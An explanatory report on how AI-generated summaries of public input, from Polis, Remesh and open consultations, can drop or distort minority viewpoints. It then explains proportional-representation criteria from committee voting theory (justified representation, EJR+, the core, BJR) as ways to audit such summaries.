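# Ensuring AI summaries of public opinion fairly represent minority viewpoints

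## How public input is turned into a summary

Governments, civic groups and peace mediators often ask people for opinions in their own words. The replies can run to thousands of pages, and the officials who act on them may read only a few, so someone has to summarize them. Beth Noveck observes in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) that this work once took teams of people days or weeks. It now often takes hours, because a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text, which can sort and write prose on request) can do much of it. Noveck also warns that "every act of compression determines what becomes visible, what disappears". People with uncommon opinions have the most to lose, since a common opinion will probably appear in even a careless summary.

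### Who takes part, and what organisers collect

In an open consultation, an authority publishes a question or a draft rule and anyone may respond. US agencies do this before they adopt most regulations, and the comments become part of the official record that must support the final rule. The European Commission runs a similar system through a web portal. Its consultation on a planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, drew 4,325 responses between July and October 2025. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) reports that 94% were short texts typed into a web form and the rest had longer documents attached.

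These participants are self-selected from whoever heard about the consultation and had time to respond. Organisers receive free text and a few facts about each sender, such as country or type of organisation, but they don't learn what senders think of each other's points.

In deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies, the organisers choose the participants. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of the population answers a questionnaire, learns about the issue, discusses it in small groups and then answers again. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) explains that the aim is to find out what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the question. Members of an assembly also learn and deliberate, but they produce a set of recommendations. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) puts the maximum size of a deliberative poll at a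 few hundred participants and the usual size of an assembly at 50 to 200. The organisers get before-and-after answers from a poll or recommendations from an assembly, along with the discussion if they record it. It is often hard for outsiders to see how the discussion leads to the recommendations, and the MIT thesis *Dialogue to Decision* describes that process as opaque.

*'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems* (Ovadya, 2023) describes three steps common to online platforms for gathering public input. Participants respond to a prompt and evaluate some of one another's responses, and the system then distils the evaluations into a result. For example, if a city asked five thousand residents about the biggest challenge facing its schools, each would write a sentence or so and then say whether they agree with a handful of sentences by others. The two best-known systems of this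 kind are Polis and Remesh.

### Polis and Remesh

Polis is an open-source web application that dates from 2012. The convener, the person running the conversation, writes some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on.

The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software analyses this table. It records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If a participant never saw a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together, and divides the participants into two to five opinion groups. The resulting report shows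 which statements distinguish each group and which ones all the groups tend to agree with.

Conveners can reject much of the public's input before it is summarised. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations, with a median of 332 participants and 128 statements. In the 64 open-ended conversations, where new statements kept arriving, conveners rejected 14,310 of the 31,948 statements submitted (45%). Large conversations raise that figure, and the median open-ended conversation rejected 30%. Rejected statements that had already gathered ten or more votes drew more passes than comparable statements but not significantly more disagreement, which suggests that moderators were more likely clearing out confusing or irrelevant material than silencing unpopular views. However, that comparison can't cover statements that nobody but their author saw.

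Statements that pass moderation still compete for attention. The median participant in an open-ended conversation voted on just 15% of the statements available, and the software weights the draw. One factor in the weight is a smoothed agreement rate, (A + 1)/(S + 2), where A is the number of agreements and S the number of votes so far. If ten people have voted and all agreed, the rate is 11/12. If all ten disagreed, it is 1/12. Polis squares the weight, so with everything else equal the first statement is 121 times as likely as the second to come up next. An opinion that its first few readers dislike may hardly get another hearing. (A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, and every statement then had the same chance.)

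Polis also leaves participants out of its opinion groups if they cast fewer than seven votes, with a few exceptions, such as people who voted on every statement open to them. In Gelauff's data, about a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and fewer than one in ten came back for a second. The groups themselves are coarse, with exactly two in 85 of the 114 conversations for which the number was recorded. A small third camp in those 85 would have to appear inside one of the two groups.

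Remesh is a commercial platform that works more like a moderated group interview. A moderator sends an open question and everyone answers in free text. Participants then vote on whether they agree with some of the other answers, and choose which they prefer in pairs of answers. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes using Remesh to draft rules for AI assistants. The researchers paid participants and recruited them to match the US census, with 200 to 300 people in an early-stage dialogue and 1,000 in a final evaluation.

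If 250 people answer one question, there are more than 62,000 pairings of a person with somebody else's answer, far too many to vote on. Remesh therefore predicts the missing votes from the votes people did cast and from the wording of the answers. Remesh's *The world's first collective dialogue system* describes its headline number, "percent agree", as an estimate of the share of participants who would agree with a response. The method makes large dialogues practical, but it presumably has the least evidence about participants whose views few others share, and they are the people a reader concerned with minority viewpoints would most want to know about.

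### From raw text to a draft

Open consultations don't include votes, so analysts have to work from the text. The details vary by project, but a typical pipeline has five steps, and an opinion can be lost at any of them.

Summarizing public input begins with cleaning the submissions. For the Digital Fairness Act, Bertaglia and colleagues set aside attachments such as appended academic papers, converted the rest to plain text and discarded pages with fewer than 30 words. They then scored each paragraph by its length and its proportion of letters to digits, and excluded low-scoring paragraphs from the language model's input. Such a filter can remove a short objection in a long position paper. The researchers logged every skipped paragraph so anyone can check what was left out.

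Cleaning also includes handling duplicates. Campaigns often give supporters a standard letter to send in, and analysts need to read it only once. But if they delete 999 of 1,000 copies without recording the number, they count a thousand people as one. They can avoid this by keeping one copy of the text with a count of its senders.

The second step turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an illustration. Say a town asks its residents about the buses, and three of the replies get these embeddings:

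- "Run the buses later at night": (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- "Extend the evening bus service": (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- "Put a ramp at every stop": (0, 0.6, 0.8)

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which multiplies them position by position, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two lengths. All three lists here have length 1, so the division changes nothing. The first two replies score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, so a computer will treat them as nearly equivalent. The first and third score 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The measure is useful but crude. "Do not run the buses later at night" shares nearly all its words with the first reply, so their embeddings can be very close even though its author wants the opposite.

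The next step is to group the texts, either by clustering or by theme coding. Clustering software gathers texts with similar embeddings, while in theme coding a person or a model attaches one or more topic labels to each text. *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) describes a system in which a model places each answer in every existing theme that fits and creates new themes for whatever is left over.

Rare opinions are especially likely to be lost at this stage because a list of themes has to be short to be useful. One study in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) prompted a model for the "top 9 most prevalent themes" in a set of online discussions, which excluded any less common theme. A second study in the same paper told the model to merge overlapping themes into one broader theme, which can hide a specific complaint inside a general one. Bertaglia and colleagues let their model add new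 topics to seven preset ones. It produced 1,458 new labels, many of them near-duplicates, which merging reduced to 224. The remaining labels included age verification and censorship by payment processors, concerns that a fixed list would have missed. An open list of themes therefore helps, but it requires someone to merge the labels correctly.

A language model then drafts the text, often from only a selection of the input. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) found that the limit on how much text a model can take in at once significantly affected the quality of the results. Konya and colleagues were looking for common ground, so they gave GPT-4 only the responses with the strongest agreement across demographic groups, which left a view popular in just one group little chance of reaching the draft. Even with complete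 input, a model may favour the majority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) takes this risk, identified in earlier research, as its starting point.

Last, people edit the summary, correcting errors, simplifying the language and cutting material. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes a project in which researchers extracted 2,480 stories and experiences from surveys and listening sessions. Two models proposed 1,048 themes, which one of the researchers reduced to 190 with some help from a model. Each theme then got three to five quotes, and the research team reviewed the results by hand. That makes 950 quotes at most, so well over half of the stories could not have been quoted. Any summary leaves out most of its material, but this becomes a problem when it leaves out the same people every time.

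### What the finished summary looks like

An extractive summary consists only of participants' own sentences. For the bus consultation, it might read, "Run the buses later at night. Put a ramp at every stop." An abstractive summary is new writing, such as "Residents want a bus service that more people can use, at more hours of the day." The abstractive version reads better, but it replaces the specific request for ramps with "more people can use". Extraction preserves participants' wording. Bertaglia and colleagues, who required a verbatim quote for every topic, could match 99.1% of the quotes to the source text. However, extraction does not ensure that the sentences are chosen fairly.

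Summaries also differ in format. A prose report is written in paragraphs, with sentences such as "Most respondents asked for later buses, while others raised accessibility." A slate is a short list of statements, each meant to express the view of some participants. Slates are easier to analyse mathematically because one can check whether each participant accepts each statement.

The simplest way to record the answer is an approval vote, in which each participant marks every statement they agree with and may mark as many as they like. An "agree" on Polis can serve as one. Suppose 100 residents vote on four statements about the buses:

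| Statement | Approvals | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Run the buses later at night | 60 | All of group A |
| Add night buses from the station | 58 | Most of group A |
| Extend the evening service to Sundays | 55 | Most of group A |
| Put a ramp at every stop | 40 | All of group B |

Groups A and B have no members in common. The town has room for three statements and takes the three with the most approvals.

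### Why accuracy is not enough

All three statements on the town's slate are real and have majority support, but they express the wishes of the same 60 people. The other 40 residents agree among themselves on what they want, yet they approve of nothing on the slate. Replacing one of the night-bus statements with the one about ramps would have given every resident at least one statement they approve of. The slate fails a minimum standard from the theory of committee elections called justified representation, which roughly means that no sufficiently large group with a shared view should end up with nothing.

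The same gap between accuracy and representation appears with real comments. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 1,260 public comments about a US rule on which foods shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. All four averaged between 93% and 96% accuracy in identifying whether a comment supported or opposed the rule, but they grouped the arguments very differently. GPT-5.4 found 237 themes on average, while Mistral-Medium, the most accurate of the four, found 137. An agency that chose its model by accuracy would have picked the one that found the fewest themes. More themes are not necessarily better, since a model can split one argument into several, but accuracy scores don't show these differences in how models group arguments.

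Judging whether a summary of public opinion is fair involves two questions that fact-checking can't answer. The first is what fair representation requires when the summary has room for only a few of the things people said. The second is how to check a finished summary against the original submissions to see whether it meets that requirement.

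## What a minority viewpoint is and how a summary can lose it

"Minority" has several meanings in discussions of public input, and a summary that treats one kind of minority fairly can still fail another.

### Five kinds of minority

The most familiar kind of minority viewpoint is one that few participants hold. If 40 of the 1,000 people who reply to a consultation want to keep a bus stop open, they are a 4% minority. Anyone can check this by counting, after deciding which replies express the same view.

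People may also believe their own view is rare, and they may be wrong. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected 1,000 opinions on US tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. It asked each participant whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and treated those who said yes as a self-reported minority.

The same researchers looked for people who argue in an unusual way. They compared the embedding of each tariff reply with its 20 nearest neighbours among people who took the same position. A reply scored highly if the space around it was much emptier than the space around its neighbours, and the researchers marked the top tenth in each camp as outliers. (This cut-off always produces some outliers, even if everyone in a camp argues in much the same way.)

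People can feel outnumbered when their view is common, or hold a rare view without feeling outnumbered. One participant, who wasn't sure whether the tariffs would help or hurt and wanted more data, felt outnumbered even though many other replies were similar. Another wrote that "tariffs help restart conversations about race and ethnicity", a very uncommon argument, and did not feel outnumbered. There was little overlap in the data between participants who felt outnumbered and those whose views were uncommon.

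Personal stories can also be unusual arguments. According to Oxford University Press' *Key Thinker*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young criticised theories of deliberation that focus on reason and impartiality because they neglect emotion and storytelling. A resident who describes falling on an icy hill may want the same thing as one who cites accident statistics, but an analyst looking for arguments might notice only the statistics.

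A minority can also be a demographic or legally protected group, such as disabled people or a religious community. Young, in *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, points out that the members of such a group usually disagree about politics. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, say that people with different social characteristics won't necessarily bring different discourses (shared ways of understanding an issue) to a discussion. Quoting one wheelchair user therefore doesn't represent wheelchair users in general.

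People often use "minority" for the weaker side in a conflict, which may be the larger one. Workers usually outnumber employers, but Young recounts an old argument from the left that the owners of capital can pass off their interests as everyone's. Displaced villagers may also outnumber the armed group that drove them out.

Proportional representation depends only on how many participants share a view. It helps a protected group or the weaker side of a conflict if enough of its members take part and want the same thing, but it gives such groups no extra protection.

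### Six ways to lose a view

Suppose a town plans to speed up a bus route by closing a stop, and a resident writes, "Please don't close the Mill Road stop. I use a wheelchair and can't get up the hill to the next one. If you close it anyway, start a door-to-door service first."

Of the 1,000 replies, 40 make these points and the other 960 support the closure. An accurate summary might read, "Forty of 1,000 respondents oppose the closure because they use wheelchairs and can't reach the next stop. If the town goes ahead, they want a door-to-door service first." Here are some faulty ones:

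| Failure | Definition | Faulty summary |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A reader can't tell that anyone holds the view | "Respondents want faster buses." |
| Merging | A vaguer statement absorbs the view and drops its specific content | "Some respondents mentioned accessibility." |
| Softening | The view appears with less force than its holders gave it | "Forty respondents would prefer to keep the Mill Road stop." |
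| Reversal of stance | Opposition becomes support, or support becomes opposition | "Forty wheelchair users support the closure if a door-to-door service replaces the stop." |
| Wrong prevalence | A reader gets the wrong idea of how common the view is | "One respondent can't reach the next stop by wheelchair." |
| False consensus | The summary presents agreement that doesn't exist | "Respondents agree on closing the stop to speed up the route." |

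A summary can include a minority viewpoint and still lose it through poor placement. The Consultation Institute's *AI in Public Consultation* warns against hiding minority viewpoints in an appendix. An official who reads only the first two pages will never see them there, so it makes sense to check that they appear in the part decision-makers read.

Merging is harder to spot because the vague statement it produces is usually true. *Social Story Frames* (2025) describes an error in summaries of online conversations called underemphasizing disagreement, where the summary correctly identified a debate but was not precise enough about what stance people had taken. "Some respondents mentioned accessibility" has the same flaw. It leaves out what the respondents wanted, so the town could act on it just by painting the kerbs.

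A summary sentence can be mostly accurate and still soften or reverse a viewpoint. The faulty summary about wheelchair users who "support the closure" contains nearly all the right facts, but it turns their fallback request into a condition for support. *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives some idea of how often people miss such errors. It took summary sentences that human readers had judged faithful, split them into smaller claims and had five judges check each claim against the source. In 13.9% of the sentences from one dataset and 9.8% from another, all five judges agreed that at least one claim lacked support. The researchers inspected ten of these sentences from each dataset by hand and confirmed real errors in four from the first and five from the second, including missing qualifications and reversed conditions. If those small samples are typical, about one in twenty of the sentences that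 people had approved contained a real error that all five judges caught.

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) cites a test in which language models often changed the meaning of public comments to a US telecommunications agency in subtle but significant ways.

A summary can overstate or understate how common a view is. "Respondents are split over Mill Road" would exaggerate the opposition from 40 objectors about as badly as "one respondent" understates it. "Some" is little better, because it could mean 40 people or 400.

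False consensus is a particular risk when a model must reconcile conflicting texts while it writes. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues studied this problem with film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026). In about 40% of the films in their dataset, critics gave explicitly opposing verdicts on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the pacing. The researchers argue that language models tend to average such disagreements away because of how they combine information, not because they lack it. Lazar and Manuali raise a similar worry about statements that a model writes to attract wide support. Participants may approve of these statements simply because they are vague enough to obscure the disagreement.

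### Hard cases

Now suppose that one of the 1,000 people, a retired engineer, writes that a bridge on the route is too weak for the town's new buses. Each statement on a slate of ten stands for 100 people, so one person is too few to claim a statement. The council still needs to know about the bridge. US agencies have a similar legal duty. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a recommendation from ACUS, which advises agencies on procedure, explains that courts require agencies to consider and respond to any comment that raises a significant issue. The duty depends on the comment's content, so one sender is enough. Dryzek and Niemeyer go further and suggest that a decision may benefit from a viewpoint that nobody holds, as when the Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against making someone a saint. So it can be fair to leave the engineer's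 point off the slate, but not out of the report. If the engineer had only asked for the buses to be painted a different color, leaving that out of both would do little harm.

A small group may also have an unusually strong interest in the outcome. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes, meaning how much it affects their lives. Feeling strongly isn't enough. They propose a voting rule in which person i's vote between options x and y has the weight

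|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

where Iᵢ(x) measures how well the person's interests fare under x. The function f is concave, so a given gain counts for more if it goes to someone who is badly off. If everyone votes for their own interests, the votes for x minus the votes for y equal the total of f(Iᵢ(x)) minus the total of f(Iᵢ(y)). The winner is therefore always the option with the higher total.

Suppose, ignoring f, that each of the 960 supporters gains 1 unit from closing the stop and each of the 40 wheelchair users loses 30. The closure then loses by 960 weighted votes to 1,200. But someone has to estimate those stakes, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate their own. Angell and Huseby also argue in *The All Affected Principle* that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of weighting votes is vulnerable to serious objections. A summary can avoid much of this trouble because it doesn't have to settle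 the decision. It can give the true number of objectors and describe what they would lose. Softening their objection to "would prefer to keep the stop" is especially damaging here, because it removes the stakes and leaves only the small number.

People can also agree on a conclusion for opposed reasons. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how participants in legal disputes often agree on a result without agreeing on any fundamental principle, and considers this a useful way to reach decisions. It is riskier in a summary, which can attribute one group's reasons to everyone. Say 200 residents oppose a new tram because they want the money for buses, while 100 oppose it because they want lower taxes. It would be accurate to report that 300 residents oppose the tram, but reporting that all 300 want better buses instead would create a false consensus. A council that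 acted on it would spend money that 100 of them wanted to keep. The summary can report the shared conclusion, but it needs to keep the reasons separate if later decisions depend on them.

In the last case, a view held by a minority of respondents is held by a majority of the population. Route Fifty's *‘Troubling’ Findings on Who Speaks Up About Housing Development* (2018) reports on a study of public meetings in Massachusetts, where 15% of commenters spoke in support of new housing. In a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same places opposed repealing a state law that lets developers bypass local zoning if they meet affordable housing criteria. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because someone can support the law without welcoming a building next door, but the gap is very large. No method of summarising can recover opinions that nobody submitted, but the writer can avoid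 an error of prevalence by writing "15% of commenters" and not "15% of residents".

### Do minorities deserve the space?

One argument for including minority viewpoints is that participants are equals. Lazar and Manuali warn that a skewed summary may amplify some voices above others. They also argue that people who lose a political contest have more reason to accept the result if they can see that the procedure was fair. If the 40 wheelchair users discover that the report never mentioned them, they have good grounds to object, even if the council would have closed the stop anyway.

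Minorities also know things that other people don't. Young gives the example of people with disabilities, who can show others the biases in how society has built its surroundings. She notes that disadvantaged people can also misjudge the causes of a problem, but privileged groups can easily mistake their own experience for the common good if nobody in a different position challenges them. Dryzek and Niemeyer add that a group that leans one way tends to move further that way as it deliberates, so opposing views need good representation from the start.

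These arguments lead to different summaries. If the goal is equality, a large group should get more space than a small one, because each member counts the same. If the goal is knowledge, every distinct viewpoint needs one clear statement, however many people hold it. Dryzek and Niemeyer take the second position and see no need for proportionality.

Dryzek and Niemeyer argue that there is room to include minorities because the number of discourses on an issue is usually small. A study of Russian politics in the late 1990s found three, and a history of US environmental politics lists eight. But specific demands are far more numerous, so this only partly solves the problem of space. Even after merging, the topic list for the Digital Fairness Act had 224 labels. Not every small group can have its own line, but a summary can make room for some by dropping repetition, such as the second and third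 statements about night buses on a slate that leaves out 40% of residents.

Another worry is that including fringe views makes them look more common than they are. If a slate gives one line to a view that 400 people share and one line to a view that four people share, a reader may assume the two are equally common. The simplest remedy is to print how many people hold each view. ACUS likewise recommends that agencies include duplicate comments in the totals they report.

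Counts of comments can also mislead. In a statement attached to the recommendation, Randolph May endorses the concern that people wrongly treat rulemaking as a plebiscite, in which the tally of comments measures public opinion. Mendelson (2021) argues, in the same debate, that comments from ordinary individuals are relevant and useful to many rules. Both can be right, since a count of respondents is informative as long as nobody presents it as a poll.

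Some submissions contain false claims. If five people write that the new buses will poison the river, the summary can attribute the claim to them and add what the town knows about it. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which classifies errors in summaries of conversations, uses the term "viewpoint distortion" for presenting a speaker's statement as fact. Attributing the claim prevents this error while still including the speaker's view.

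Abusive replies are harder to handle. An editor can often remove an insult and keep the complaint, but some demands are themselves abusive, such as a call to ban an ethnic group from the buses. Young's case for hearing claims of injustice doesn't oblige a town to include such a demand in a slate. The convener can leave it out and record how many such replies came in and why the slate omits them. ACUS recommends a similar note in the public record when an agency removes a comment that someone sent under another person's name.

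## Justified representation and its stronger forms

A slate of five statements can't hold every view in a consultation, so somebody has to decide which groups are entitled to a statement. People who elect a committee face the same problem, because the largest bloc can win every seat if voters tick names and the names with the most ticks win. Work on fairer rules goes back at least to 1895, when the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed one. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, credit Halpern and colleagues with observing that choosing statements from people's votes is itself a committee election. The statements are the candidates, the participants are the voters, and agreeing with a statement counts as approving a candidate.

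N is the set of n participants, and C is the set of candidate statements. Participant i approves the statements in Aᵢ. The slate W contains k statements from C, and the quota n/k is the number of people each statement would represent if the participants were split equally among them. For a group of participants S, all(S) is the set of statements that every member approves, and any(S) is the set of statements that at least one member approves.

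Suppose a town asks 100 residents whether to close its high street to cars. The slate has room for five statements, so the quota is 100/5 = 20. The residents form four groups:

| Residents | View |
|---|---|
| 62 | Close the street to cars |
| 22 | Keep it open |
| 10 | Close it at weekends only |
| 6 | Let the shopkeepers decide |

Each view has at least five candidate statements. For example, "Ban cars from the high street" and "Keep the high street for people on foot" both express the majority's view. Residents approve every statement that expresses their view and no others. If the town takes the five statements with the most approvals, all five will call for a car-free high street.

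### The minimum standard

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, introduced justified representation (JR), the standard that the slate of night-bus statements failed. Formally, a slate satisfies JR if there is no group S with

|S| ≥ n/k,  |all(S)| ≥ 1  and  |any(S) ∩ W| = 0.

Justified representation requires that if a group at least as large as the quota agrees on a candidate statement, at least one member approves of something on the slate. The five majority statements fail this test because the 22 residents who want to keep the street open exceed the quota and agree with each other, but approve of none of the five. Replacing one majority statement with "Keep the high street open" fixes this.

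It might seem that checking JR means looking at every possible group, and 100 people form an astronomical number of groups. Aziz and colleagues point out that it is enough to go through the statements one at a time. For each statement, count the participants who approve it and approve nothing on the slate. JR fails exactly when one of these counts reaches the quota. On the all-majority slate, "Keep the high street open" has a count of 22. (Dividing the highest count by the quota gives the JR value, a score for testing finished summaries.)

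Some slate always satisfies JR. One way to build it is to add statements one at a time, each time choosing the statement with the most supporters among people who don't yet support anything on the slate. Suppose a group of quota size shared a statement but still supported nothing on the finished slate. Their shared statement was available in every round, so each of the k chosen statements must have gained at least a quota of new supporters. Together, those supporters would include all n participants, which contradicts the assumption that the group supported nothing on the slate.

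JR only requires that one member of the group approves a statement on the slate. Requiring this for every member can be impossible. Aziz and colleagues give an example with nine participants, four candidate statements and three places on the slate. Each statement has three supporters, which is exactly the quota, and at least one of the three approves nothing else, so satisfying everyone would take all four statements. A person can therefore belong to a group that counts as represented and still approve nothing on the slate.

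A more serious weakness is that JR guarantees large groups too little. The town could publish one majority statement, one for the 22, two for the weekend group and one for the shopkeepers' group. This slate satisfies JR because both groups above the quota have a statement. But 62 residents get a fifth of the space and 16 residents get three-fifths, so someone who skims the slate might conclude that weekend closure is the most popular option. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, cite earlier research in which one or two statements were typically enough to satisfy JR on a slate of eight, which leaves the other six or seven unconstrained.

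### Bigger groups, bigger claims

An obvious remedy is to let claims grow with size, so that a group as large as two quotas deserves two statements. Proportional justified representation (PJR) and extended justified representation (EJR) both do this. They apply to every group S and every whole number ℓ from 1 to k for which

|S| ≥ ℓ · n/k  and  |all(S)| ≥ ℓ.

PJR and EJR apply to any group that is large enough to deserve ℓ statements and agrees on at least ℓ. PJR requires |any(S) ∩ W| ≥ ℓ, meaning the slate must contain at least ℓ statements that are each approved by at least one member of the group. EJR requires |Aᵢ ∩ W| ≥ ℓ for some member i, meaning at least one member must personally approve at least ℓ statements on the slate. When ℓ = 1, both are the same as JR.

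In the town, the 62 residents exceed three quotas, so PJR and EJR each entitle them to three statements. The 22 are entitled to one, and the fifth place can go to any group. According to Dong and Peters (2026) in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, the widely accepted answer when voters divide neatly into parties is that each party gets at least its share of the seats, rounded down. The majority's share is 62% of five, or 3.1, and the four groups' shares round down to 3, 1, 0 and 0.

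PJR and EJR can give different results when groups overlap. Aziz and colleagues describe an example in which eight participants fill a slate with four places, so the quota is two. Participants 1 to 4 each approve only one statement, all different. Participants 5 to 8 each approve a different one of those four statements, and all of them also approve two more, a and b. A slate of the first four statements satisfies PJR and gives everyone exactly one statement they approve. It violates EJR because participants 5 to 8 make up two quotas and agree on a and b, yet none of them approves two statements on the slate. Any other slate leaves at least one of the first four participants with no statement they approve. PJR is the better criterion here if a summary is meant to let everyone find their own view in it.

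Both axioms also depend on large groups agreeing on several statements, and real voters often don't agree that much. For example, all 62 majority residents might approve "Ban cars from the high street", while each of the other majority statements gets only 55 approvals because a few people overlooked it. Then no group of 60 residents agrees on three statements, so EJR guarantees the majority only two. *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (Brill and Peters, 2023) cites experiments in which large groups with that much agreement seemed uncommon. They are probably rarer still in open-ended Polis conversations, where the typical participant votes on only a small share of the statements.

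Brill and Peters therefore proposed EJR+, which requires a group to agree on only one missing statement. A slate satisfies EJR+ if, for every ℓ, every statement c outside the slate and every group S of at least ℓ · n/k people who all approve c, some member of S approves at least ℓ statements on the slate. If the town prints two majority statements and leaves out "Ban cars from the high street", all 62 residents approve the missing statement and none of them approves three statements on the slate, so the slate violates EJR+ even though it satisfies EJR.

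EJR+ is also much easier to check. For each missing statement and each ℓ, an auditor counts the supporters who approve fewer than ℓ statements on the slate and sees whether the count reaches ℓ quotas. Checking EJR is coNP-complete, so computer scientists don't expect any method to be fast on all large cases. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026) notes that this makes it infeasible to measure how often a voting rule violates EJR in real data. This alone is reason to prefer EJR+ for auditing published summaries.

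### The core

Groups can also make claims without agreeing on everything. A slate is in the core if there is no non-empty group S and alternative set of statements T with

|S| ≥ |T| · n/k  and  |Aᵢ ∩ T| > |Aᵢ ∩ W| for every i in S.

T contains no more statements than the group's share of the places, and every member of the group approves of more statements in T than on the whole slate.

Aziz and colleagues give an example of a slate that satisfies EJR but is outside the core. There are 20 participants and ten places, so the quota is two participants. Three participants approve x₁ and y, three approve x₁ and z, and the other 14 approve x₂ to x₁₀. The slate x₁ to x₁₀ satisfies EJR, but the first six participants approve only x₁ from it. They make up three quotas, which entitles them to three places, and filling those with x₁, y and z would give each of them two statements they approve. EJR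 allows the original slate because x₁ is the only statement all six approve.

For years nobody knew whether every election has a slate in the core. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proved that every election does, and gave an algorithm that finds such a slate in reasonable time. The existence proof has also passed the proof checker Lean.

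Checking whether a given slate is in the core is coNP-complete, but Becker and colleagues define a stronger condition, core+, that a computer can check quickly. It works like a set of accounts. Each participant has a budget of 1, pays some of it to statements on the slate that they approve, and keeps the rest in reserve. The accounts must meet three conditions:

- Nobody pays more to any one statement than they keep in reserve.
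- No statement on the slate receives more than the quota in total.
- The supporters of any missing statement hold less than the quota in reserve between them.

If payments like these exist, the slate satisfies core+ and is therefore in the core. A town slate with three majority statements, one for the 22 and one for the weekend group meets every condition. Each majority resident can pay 1/4 to each of the three statements and keep 1/4. Each statement then receives 62/4 = 15.5, and the supporters of a fourth majority statement have 15.5 left, which is below 20. The 22 can each pay 1/2 and keep 1/2, which leaves them 11. The weekend group can do the same and keep 5, and the shopkeepers' group keeps its whole budget of 6.

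If the slate had only one majority statement, each majority resident would have to keep at least 1/2. Their combined reserve would be at least 31, which is enough to show that the majority deserves more.

The implications between these axioms run as follows:

- core+ ⇒ core ⇒ EJR ⇒ PJR ⇒ JR
- core+ ⇒ EJR+ ⇒ EJR

The core and EJR+ don't imply each other. The slate x₁ to x₁₀ above satisfies EJR+ but is outside the core. For an example of the reverse, suppose two participants are choosing a slate of two statements. One approves a and c, and the other approves b and c. The slate {a, b} is in the core, because no pair of statements would give both people two approvals. It violates EJR+, because both people approve c, which isn't on the slate, and neither approves two statements that are. So EJR+ can require a summary to include a statement that both people approve, where the core would allow a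 separate statement for each.

### Matching each person to one statement

All of these stronger axioms count how many statements a person approves. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead treat a statement as a description of somebody's whole viewpoint, and ask whether each person has one statement that describes theirs well. Boehmer and colleagues later extended their paper, *Generative Social Choice*.

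They replace approval with a utility uᵢ(α), a number for how well statement α expresses participant i's view. Their axiom is balanced justified representation (BJR). A slate W satisfies BJR if some function ω matches each participant to a statement on the slate so that every statement gets n/k participants, rounded up or down, and there is no group S, possible statement α and threshold θ with

|S| ≥ n/k,  uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every i in S  and  uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S.

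No group of quota size may have a statement that gives every member at least a certain level of utility while all their assigned statements give them less than that level. With simple approvals, utility is either 1 or 0, so the only threshold that matters is 1.

Each statement in the town is assigned exactly 20 residents. If the majority of 62 gets only two statements, 22 of its members agree with each other but have no statement of their own, so BJR fails. The majority therefore needs three statements and the 22 residents who want to keep the street open need one, which leaves two people over from each group. These four are assigned to the fifth statement along with the ten from the weekend group and the six who trust the shopkeepers. At most ten of these 20 residents agree on anything, which is too few to require a particular statement under BJR. A town that cares about minority views would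 give the fifth place to the weekend group, but a fourth statement about banning cars would also satisfy BJR.

PJR, EJR, EJR+ and the core require the same split in this example, and they can do so without matching anybody to a statement. The reason for matching appears when people like some statements more than others. Suppose a summary of two bus passengers' views has room for two statements, and each passenger scores the candidates from 0 to 3:

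| Statement | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Put a ramp at the library stop | 3 | 0 |
| Run the last bus at midnight | 0 | 3 |
| Buses should suit everyone | 2 | 2 |
| The bus service should improve | 2 | 2 |

The two specific requests give each passenger a total of 3, while the two platitudes give each a total of 4. The versions of EJR that add up utilities therefore reject the specific requests. Only the specific requests satisfy BJR, since either passenger could otherwise point to a missing statement with a score of 3. These numbers come from Fish and colleagues, who warn that adding up agreement would produce "vague, inoffensive statements" that reveal little about what people think. It would also reward the kind of merging that turns a request for ramps into a remark about accessibility.

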